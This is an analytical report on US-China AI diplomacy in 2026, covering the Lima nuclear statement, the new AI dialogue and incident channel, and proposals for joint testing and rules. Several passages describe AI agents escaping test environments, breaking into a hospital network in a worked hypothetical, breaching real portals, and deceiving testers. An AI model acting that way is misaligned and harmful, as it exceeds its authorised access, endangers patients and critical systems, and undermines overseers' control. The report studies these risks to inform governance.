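China has long refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to WFTV. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated after the summit that such negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Talks about risk could suit Beijing better, because it could discuss false alarms or the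 role of AI without revealing or limiting how many warheads it has.

### Are such statements empty?

The Lima statement may have changed nothing, because no government needs a foreign leader's encouragement to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can check whether either side complies, and the next president can ignore it. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still, because the two governments have published no wording that either could accuse the other of breaking.

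Competition between the two countries makes the problem worse. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told WFTV that trust was very low and that neither country had much reason to restrict itself unless it believed the other would do the same. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, argued in the bdnews24 analysis that the summits served Xi's goal of "dragging things out" and continuing to talk. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

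The strongest evidence against the sceptical view of Lima is how long agreement took. If Chinese officials had considered the sentence meaningless, they could have accepted it at Woodside and gained goodwill. Instead they held out for a year and declined a broader version in Seoul. They evidently thought that people would remember a published sentence, and that it could lead to modest problems, such as questions about their nuclear forces or further requests.

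A published sentence can also be useful inside a government. An officer who opposes a plan to automate part of the launch process can point out that the president has promised the opposite. Diplomats can start the next meeting from an agreed text instead of arguing again about whether the subject belongs on the agenda. Such discussions are secret, so it is difficult to show that either has happened since Lima. The Chinese and American accounts of Shenzhen do not mention the Lima sentence, which suggests that neither president was building on it directly.

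Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985. Two years later they signed the treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range missiles, though the treaty needed much more than a slogan. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence together. Less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of alert. In both cases, what followed the statement depended on what the governments wanted.

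Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the 2026 declaration "a reasonable down payment on stability" but said it was still far from arms control. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed its sentence on nuclear war but told The Korea Times that "we need much more than rhetoric". Both assessments would also apply to the Lima statement. It is a real but very limited norm, in that two nuclear powers have said publicly, in similar words, that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

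The Shenzhen understanding is not yet a norm, because China has not publicly accepted the part about military decisions. For now, it is useful as an agenda for talks. Liao told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should "do this homework before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officials could begin with cases like the four above and write down what a person must do in each. Agreeing only that someone must give the first order would change very little. A requirement that an officer have enough time and information to reject a target would restrict how both armed forces use AI, but would be much harder to negotiate.

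## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a government dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Both governments published the agreement in almost the same words. Its passage on AI is three sentences long and does not mention weapons. The later Shenzhen understanding has no published text.

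### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump said he would welcome Xi to Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Progress on AI was modest. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the newly announced channels were.

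On 21 July, Reuters first reported a plan for official AI talks, according to Asia Times (2026). Four days earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Chinese commentators concluded that Washington wanted to talk because it feared falling behind, and expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

Accidents with AI agents probably gave both governments a more practical reason to agree to the channel. VOA reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American company built the models in both cases, but such an agent could just as easily enter Chinese computers. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

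On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They mainly discussed trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in a single sentence at the end. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

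Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should work together to prevent its misuse. Trump answered that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. Both remarks come from the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as relayed by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in *中美启动“超级智能”对话* (roughly, "China and the US launch 'super intelligence' dialogue").

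### The two texts

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time. China published its list of eight results on 26 September, with AI as the seventh item.

The table compares the American passage, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with China's English version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The last column contains a translation of the Chinese-language version from the state broadcaster CCTV, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

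| Element | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | China-US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
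| Date | The next exchange will occur "by November 2026" | The next exchange will occur "in November 2026" | The next dialogue will take place in November this year |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same in the present tense, with "AI" for "SI" | They agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

Officials must have drafted the passage together, because the two English versions share even the slightly odd phrase "next exchange".

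The word "next" implies an earlier exchange, probably the AI discussion in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an earlier bulletin, also refers to the "next round", but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks "inaugural".

The two dates differ slightly, since an October meeting would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". This had little practical effect, because both presidents already planned to be in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

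On 25 September the White House said the dialogue had been established, but that the two sides had only agreed to establish the channel. Bessent still described the channel that way on 10 November, according to The Straits Times, so it may not yet be possible to send a warning through it.

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept "AI" in its own text. The two terms cover the same subject, since Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "AI" in all government documents. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a definition of "SI incidents" would have to make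 clear that incidents involving ordinary AI count.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, was asked whether the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach and whether China was changing its position. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance and called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Sputnik's Chinese-language *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The two governments could still run a narrow warning system without agreeing on who should govern AI.

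### Why the Treasury leads

Neither text names anyone to head the dialogue. Bessent and He, who already had a working relationship from the trade negotiations, have led the talks. In Geneva, American technology officials had met with a Chinese diplomat responsible for relations with a region. Bessent and He are at least both senior economic officials who can reach their presidents quickly.

The Treasury has little authority over AI. It can impose sanctions and screen investments, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The Department of Homeland Security includes CISA, the agency that helps companies and hospitals deal with cyberattacks. Bessent would need both departments' help to run a warning system, but neither reports to him. He Lifeng, who is mainly responsible for the economy, has a similar problem because China's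 internet regulator and police handle cyber incidents.

Putting the Treasury in charge of the talks also ties AI to trade. The trade teams meet often and can discuss AI without arranging a separate summit, but a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. According to Mint, the two countries extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, so it runs out around 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, Bessent and He would be arguing about tariffs, and either could postpone the AI talks to put pressure on the other.

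The subjects Bessent has mentioned for the talks include AI agents that nobody can control and the danger that terrorists or criminals could use AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons, Yeni Şafak reports. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report on ifeng, the website of a Hong Kong-based broadcaster. In that account, only Bessent discussed a warning channel. This and the American proposal in September suggest that the channel is mainly Washington's idea, though China agreed to it in writing.

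### The exchange due in November

Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. It is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. They may have met privately during the summit, but no public readout of a session had appeared by early December.

The two governments' public statements on guardrails and human control include no procedure for reporting an AI incident. According to KJZZ, the trip as a whole produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes.

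That may be normal for a new dialogue. Before the summit, experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would count as a success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this kind of conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". The public does not know whether American and Chinese officials had such a conversation.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The September texts set no date for an exchange after November, so the summit is an obvious occasion for one, though neither text promises it. Any result would probably come from talks between the two presidents rather than from the G20, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The trade truce will have only a few weeks left by then, which may leave less time to discuss AI.

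### How a warning would travel

An incident channel has to carry information from a company in one country to officials in the other. The company must first detect that its AI has done something harmful and report it to its own government. Officials there then judge whether the event meets an agreed threshold of seriousness. If it does, they message the other government, which has to answer.

American and Chinese laws cover the early steps in part.

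| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the event | California requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents | Network operators must monitor their networks and keep logs for at least six months |
| The company tells its government | No general federal duty for AI companies. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027 | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents, usually within one to four hours, under rules in force since November 2025 |
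| Officials apply a threshold | The federal government grades cyber incidents by severity, but no law sets a threshold for warning another country | The same |
| One government sends a message | No law requires it | No law requires it |
| The other government answers | No law requires it | No law requires it |

In the United States, the information may not reach the federal government. Californian companies report to a state emergency office, which may pass the report on but does not have to. California's law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some kinds of deception by a model also count. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported. A separate federal law passed in 2022 would require hospitals and other critical operators to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but CISA repeatedly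 postponed the rule that would put it into effect. That law covers the victims of attacks, not the companies whose AI caused them.

China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules are also written mainly for operators of damaged networks in China. A Chinese developer whose agent harmed only foreign computers might have no clear duty to report the incident. This gap may matter less than it would in the United States because the Chinese government can, in practice, demand information from a company whenever it likes, although officials can only ask about incidents they have heard of.

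To send or answer a message, each government needs an office open at night, with staff who understand the technical details and have permission to speak. Neither needs a new law, because diplomacy is already part of a government's job. Triolo, the consultant who told VOA that both countries need domestic reporting rules first, suggests that the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Two months after the summit agreement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

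### What should trigger a message

Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Chinese list defines an incident. Triolo told VOA he thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also speaking to VOA, expects governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical harm or heavy economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

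Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings than Chan's, but many more of them. Suppose agents from one country break into computers in the other 300 times a year, and three of those break-ins do serious harm. Triolo's trigger would produce about six messages a week, and Chan's three a year. Handling six a week would keep staff in practice, but they could easily overlook a serious one. They would take each message seriously if only three came a year, but every one would arrive after the damage had begun.

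Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. This suggests a way to combine the other two proposals, in which technical staff would exchange routine reports of break-ins, senior officials would handle serious harm, and the presidents would hear only about the gravest cases.

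The channel is poorly suited to deliberate attacks because a government will not report its own secret operation. It could, however, warn the other side about criminals using a model from its own country.

It is also unclear which government should send the warning. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". This is simple when a company runs its model on its own servers, but Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American bank, its Chinese developer would probably not know. A workable rule would have to cover whoever learns of the danger first, not only the country that built the model.

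### The example of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 so that their leaders could communicate in a crisis. Despite its name, the hotline carried written messages and was never a telephone. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a closer model for AI incidents, because officials use them to exchange notifications without involving a president.

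The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 1987 and opened them the following year. The American centre is in the State Department, and the one in Moscow is in the defence ministry. Staff are on duty day and night and send messages in agreed formats. Before testing a long-range missile, for instance, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Under the New START treaty, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

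This routine is useful in itself because staff who send ordinary messages every week know that the equipment works and know their counterparts' habits. Political trouble has not always stopped the messages. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

Three features of the centres would be hard to reproduce for AI:

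- Governments own the missiles, so officials already have the information. Private companies would have most of the information about an AI incident.
- Governments plan missile tests and can announce them. Nobody can give 24 hours' notice of an accident.
- Satellites can detect a missile launch, so each side can check many of the other's notifications. A government may have no way to check what a foreign company's software did.

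Washington and Moscow also have a 1971 agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Covering unexplained incidents would be valuable in an AI agreement too, because a government could then send a warning before it knew the cause.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres for notifications about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the United States used this link to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The link worked, but better communication could not resolve the dispute because the interference was deliberate.

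### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws in a copy of a computer network, and an engineer has mistakenly left an internet connection open. At 18:00 on Friday in San Francisco (10:00 on Saturday in Chengdu), the agent gets out and finds a group of Chinese hospitals that use the same software as the copy. The table shows one way the next 30 hours could go.

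| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospitals' network. An automatic alert goes to an engineer who has left work. | Nobody notices. |
| 1 | Nobody has read the alert. | Patient records and laboratory systems fail at four hospitals, which start turning ambulances away. |
| 2 | Nobody has read the alert. | The hospitals report the failure to the authorities. |
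| 5 | The engineer sees the alert and stops the agent, but does not know what it has done. | Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. |
| 9 | The company finds the hospitals' address in the agent's records and calls its lawyers. | Security officials suspect an American intelligence operation. |
| 14 | The company tells a federal agency. | Rumours of an American attack spread online. |
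| 20 | Officials confirm that no American agency was involved and argue about the wording of a message. | Leaders consider a public accusation and a cyberattack in return. |
| 22 | Washington sends the message. | A duty officer receives it and passes it up. |
| 30 | Washington receives its first answer. | Beijing asks how to undo the changes that the agent made. |

In this account, Beijing suspects the United States for 13 hours before it hears anything, even though nobody has acted in bad faith. Any of three problems could have made the delay longer or stopped the message.

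Neither side can easily establish what happened. The Chinese investigators have found rented servers, which a spy, a criminal or a careless company could have used.

Richardson, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told AFP that it is often hard to judge quickly whether a state, an individual or an accident caused an AI incident, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The Americans also have to connect one company's alert to a failure on another continent and rule out their own secret operations, which an intelligence agency may be unwilling to discuss with the Treasury.

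Secrecy may limit what the message contains. The hospitals most need to know which software flaw the agent used and how to undo its changes. But American hospitals may have the same flaw, and intelligence agencies may want to exploit it elsewhere, so officials could leave the flaw out. If a Chinese agent had disabled an American hospital, Chinese law would also stop the Chinese company from freely warning the hospital itself. Since 2021 China has barred organisations from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker.

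Fear of blame slows everyone down. The company's lawyers expect lawsuits and advise it to wait until it is certain. They could also argue that California's deadlines do not apply because nobody has been hurt yet. American officials worry that Beijing will treat a warning as a confession and demand compensation. If the roles were reversed, Chinese officials might say nothing until their leaders had settled on a position, as they did after the aircraft collision of 2001.

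A rule allowing incomplete messages would save the most time. At hour 6, the US government could have written that an American company's agent might have entered Chinese computers, that the company had stopped it, and that more information would follow. It could have done so without admitting fault. But the engineer would have had to call a government office at once, and no federal law requires the company to do that.

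China could also ask first. At hour 5 its investigators knew which servers the traffic came from, and American officials could have asked the owner to identify the renter. The victim usually notices the harm before anyone else, so a right to ask would help even when the company responsible had noticed nothing or was hiding the accident. Beijing would have to reveal some of what it had traced, but much less than in a public accusation.

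### Doubts about the channel

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to cooperate. Richardson thinks the channel could become an initial safeguard but is unlikely to become a comprehensive international system of rules.

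The hospital case suggests a further doubt, because a warning has to survive every step. Suppose a company detects an incident half the time and, having detected it, tells its government 60 per cent of the time. Officials then judge it serious enough in 70 per cent of cases, send a message in 80 per cent of those, and get a useful answer to 70 per cent of the messages. These numbers are invented, but together they give

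0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12.

The channel would work in about one case in eight. Better communications equipment would hardly change this. If a law raised the share of detected incidents that companies report from 60 to 90 per cent, the channel would work in about 18 per cent of cases.

A government could also abuse the channel by attacking a network and then calling it an accident. This is a serious objection, since the other side could not inspect the software. But the sender would have to admit that the agent came from its country, and the victim could ask for the technical details needed to remove it. The sender would then have to provide them, which would help end its own attack, or refuse and look guilty.

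Supporters make modest claims for the channel, which strengthens their case. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence between them. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Even if the channel worked only one time in eight, preventing a single retaliation for an accident could justify the cost of a small office.

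The channel can help only when both governments want to avoid a crisis and one of them knows something the other does not. Both conditions are more likely to be met in an accident than in a dispute over Taiwan, since neither side gains from a runaway AI agent. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

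## Proposals for what further talks could achieve

The incident channel could carry a warning after an AI system caused harm. To prevent such harm, officials and researchers have suggested that the two governments exchange methods for testing frontier models, agree on rules for encounters between autonomous craft, make the promise about nuclear weapons easier to check, act together against criminals and terrorists who use AI, or limit how fast companies develop it. Two research papers from 2025 help show which of these steps rivals could safely take together.

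### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already held similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. Bilingual researchers read these line by line and picked out 430 passages about the dangers of AI or ways to govern it. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

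| Agreement | Dangers | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, and users who know too little about a system | Using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias, weak cybersecurity, and capabilities that threaten national security | Testing models, outside audits, registration and watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Legal liability, disclosure, and controls on data and computing power |

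China and the United States agree most on subjects that hardly need diplomacy, such as making software reliable, which every government wants. They differ more on dangerous capabilities. Both mention chemical weapons, but a Chinese state think tank lists hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, next to gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to what a person could already find on the internet. Chinese standard-setters mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft.

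Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the US and Chinese governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state groups. They would leave the safety of ordinary commercial products to standards bodies.

The American half of the evidence is dated because it relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers settled disagreements about grades by discussion and did not measure how often they had initially agreed. They acknowledge that talks on areas of common ground would not necessarily be the most valuable.

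Newer Chinese documents suggest that agreement has grown. In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found only some Chinese concern about models that escape human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 now covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance, not law. Bessent's list of subjects for the AI dialogue, which includes testing and non-state groups, closely matches what Siddiqui and colleagues recommended, though he may well have arrived at it independently.

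### Why some safety research also raises capability

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of rivals doing safety research together: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal secrets or create an opening for sabotage. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks, using technical reasoning and past examples rather than experiments.

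| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used | Inspectors may see secret equipment | Good |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may push rules that favour their own companies | Good |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner may use it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
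| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can attack networks | The methods may also improve the model | Harder |

Evaluations can raise capability because testers must get a model's best performance out of it to learn how dangerous it could be. For instance, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find hidden abilities, and developers can use them to build better products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants a model with that skill a score to aim for.

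Some methods for making models safer also make them more useful. For example, when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the model becomes more useful and less likely to say harmful things.

Verification usually avoids this problem because it only confirms an existing claim. If a company says it used a certain amount of computing power, checking that figure would not help anyone build a better model. Protocols are similarly safe when they only record what both sides already know.

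Verification still carries some risk. An inspector in a data centre could learn how its security works, and a partner who helped write the checking software could hide a flaw that lets their own side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Bucknall and colleagues' distinction between low-risk and high-risk research is useful, but it covers only technical danger. They did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation, so a subject they consider low-risk may also be unimportant.

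### Exchanging methods for testing frontier models

On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. He did not describe the exchange. In a simple version, government testers from each country would explain which dangers they look for, how they run each test and which results alarm them. Each side would then test its own country's models.

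Even a dull detail, such as the number of attempts a model is given, can change the result of a safety test. Suppose a model can break into a practice network in 2 per cent of its attempts. A laboratory that lets it try 10 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no break-in and calling the model safe, compared with less than 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰) for a laboratory that lets it try 200 times. Two honest laboratories could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Agreeing on the number of attempts would make their results comparable without teaching either laboratory how to make a model better at breaking in.

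The United States would benefit from better tests of Chinese models because anyone can download many of them, and a developer cannot recall a model after release. China would learn from testers who work with the most capable models, and would help shape standards that its companies may have to meet abroad. Each side would reveal some of what it considers dangerous and, by implication, some of what it has overlooked.

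China's compliance would be easier to check than that of the US, because American testers can download an open Chinese model and repeat the tests. Most leading American models stay on their companies' servers, so Chinese officials would have to trust published results or ask for access, which the companies would probably refuse.

Critics can fairly object that sharing American test methods would help Chinese developers catch up, since Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. To reduce this risk, the two sides could share the list of dangers, the number of attempts and the result that should delay a release, but withhold the test questions and the techniques for getting a model's best performance. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese tests concentrated on politically sensitive content, so even a list of other dangers might improve them.

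### An incidents agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and captains sometimes tried to force the other side to give way. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. On 25 May 1972 the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow.

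Under Warner and Gorshkov's agreement, captains had to follow the international collision rules, keep out of the way of the other side's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance between them. The navies had to announce dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. They exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés and reviewed the agreement every year. In 1985 a later navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

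The 1972 rules depend on captains, but an autonomous craft has none on board, so a modern agreement would have to set rules for software. It is unclear whether the 2014 US-Chinese rules cover such craft, so the two armed forces could add an annex to those rules rather than write new ones.

Suppose again that two drones are flying straight at each other and detect each other five seconds before they would collide. Each takes one second to react, then turns to its own right with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. In the remaining four seconds, each moves 40 metres to the side (½ × 5 × 4²) in opposite directions, so they pass 80 metres apart. If one turns right and the other turns left, both move towards the same side and still collide. Even drones with excellent software are therefore safe only if their engineers have programmed the same rule.

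An annex could also require each craft to signal that it is uncrewed, and to leave the area on a steady course if it loses contact with its operator. No craft should fire in response to a collision unless a person orders it to. A state would have the right to recover the wreckage of any craft it owned.

Both armed forces would lose fewer craft and be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. They would have to reveal a little about how their craft behave, though not the control software, and give up some freedom to harass each other. Compliance would be easy to check because each side can record the other's movements on radar and video, and officers could compare the recordings at their annual maritime meetings.

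However, a Chinese operator who knew that an American drone had to turn right could repeatedly fly at it to push it off its route. The rule should therefore apply only when a collision is imminent, and the annex should forbid such deliberate approaches, just as the 1972 agreement forbade simulated attacks. A ban would not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, although the agreement was in force. But repeated harassment would leave a record, and the country being harassed could stop giving way.

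China objects more generally that rules make American patrols near its coast safer and so encourage them. This objection may matter less as China's forces travel farther. Chinese warships have sailed near Alaska and around Australia, where their crews benefit from the same rules.

### Checks on the nuclear promise

The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Readers can easily mistake it for a broader commitment. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, describe it as including an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but neither government's text includes this.

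Neither country will let the other inspect its launch software, so officials would need steps they can check from outside. Each government could begin by publishing a list of the tasks that only people may do, such as confirming a missile warning, raising the alert level and sending a launch order. If officials later wanted to automate one of these tasks, they would have to break or revise that public commitment.

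The two sides could also notify each other before missile tests. China has had an agreement with Russia to do this since 2009, and in September 2024 it told Washington in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific. A standing agreement would help officers who monitor warning systems, because they could compare an alert with a list of expected launches. Satellites and radar would show whether each notice was accurate.

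A more ambitious step would be to hold demonstrations. Visitors could watch a drill in which a false missile warning reaches a duty officer, who must check it with a second officer before anyone can pass it on. They would see the procedure but not the real sensors, codes or software. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which was more intrusive. Bucknall and colleagues write that this experiment helped later progress on arms control.

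Each country would benefit if the other's officers were less likely to believe a false alarm. China would give away more because its arsenal is smaller and it relies partly on secrecy to protect its weapons from a first strike. That is a good reason to begin with test notices, which reveal little that satellites would not.

No demonstration can prove that a country has no hidden automation, because a government could stage an honest-looking drill and run a different system the next day. The steps are still useful because test notices reduce false alarms even if the sender is lying about everything else, and officers who rehearse questioning a machine's output are more likely to do so in a crisis.

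In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from preventing accidents and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A method for training officers to question an AI warning might meet the same two conditions.

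### Joint action against criminals and terrorists

Bessent has named misuse by non-state groups as a subject for the dialogue, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a special working group on it. Both governments worry that thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A group with the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

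The working group could agree on common security measures for model weights, which each government would apply to its own companies. Police and cyber agencies could warn each other when criminals used a model from one country against victims in the other. The governments could also require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would be useful because a terrorist with good instructions still needs materials.

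Both countries would gain some protection for their hospitals, banks and cities. Each would have to reveal some of what its investigators know, and perhaps how they learned it. Outsiders could judge compliance by whether a government answered requests, shut down servers and made arrests, but it would be harder for them to tell whether an agency had found nothing or had chosen not to look.

The hardest problem is deciding who counts as a criminal or terrorist. Beijing could ask for information about dissidents abroad, and Washington could accuse hackers it believes Chinese intelligence protects. The two sides could avoid some of this by listing acts instead of groups. The list would include acts that are crimes whoever commits them, such as attacking a hospital's computers or trying to make a deadly virus, but not organising a protest. Each government should also be able to refuse a request.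 As a precedent, Bucknall and colleagues mention the two countries' agreement to work together against money laundering that uses cryptocurrency.

Joint action would work best for models that developers have not yet released, since it would not recover those that anyone can already download. This is another reason to agree on how to test models before release.

### Limits on the pace of development

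On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his main proposals as independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between leading developers and more international cooperation.

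An agreement between the two governments could cap the computing power a company uses to train one model, or require companies to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability. It could also regulate how much companies spend on safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

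Both countries would gain time to develop safeguards. Deciding what each must give up is much harder, because every simple limit favours one side. In an invented example, the largest American training run uses 500 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 100.

| Limit | Largest US run after two years | Largest Chinese run after two years | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country stays at its present level | 500 | 100 | China, which could never catch up |
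| Both have the same cap of 500 | 500 | Up to 500 | The United States, which could lose its lead |
| Both may grow by 50 per cent a year | 1,125 | 225 | China, because the gap grows from 400 to 900 |

A rule based on dangerous abilities looks more neutral, but it would probably stop American companies first because their models are more advanced. Those companies would accept it only if they trusted Chinese companies to stop at the same point.

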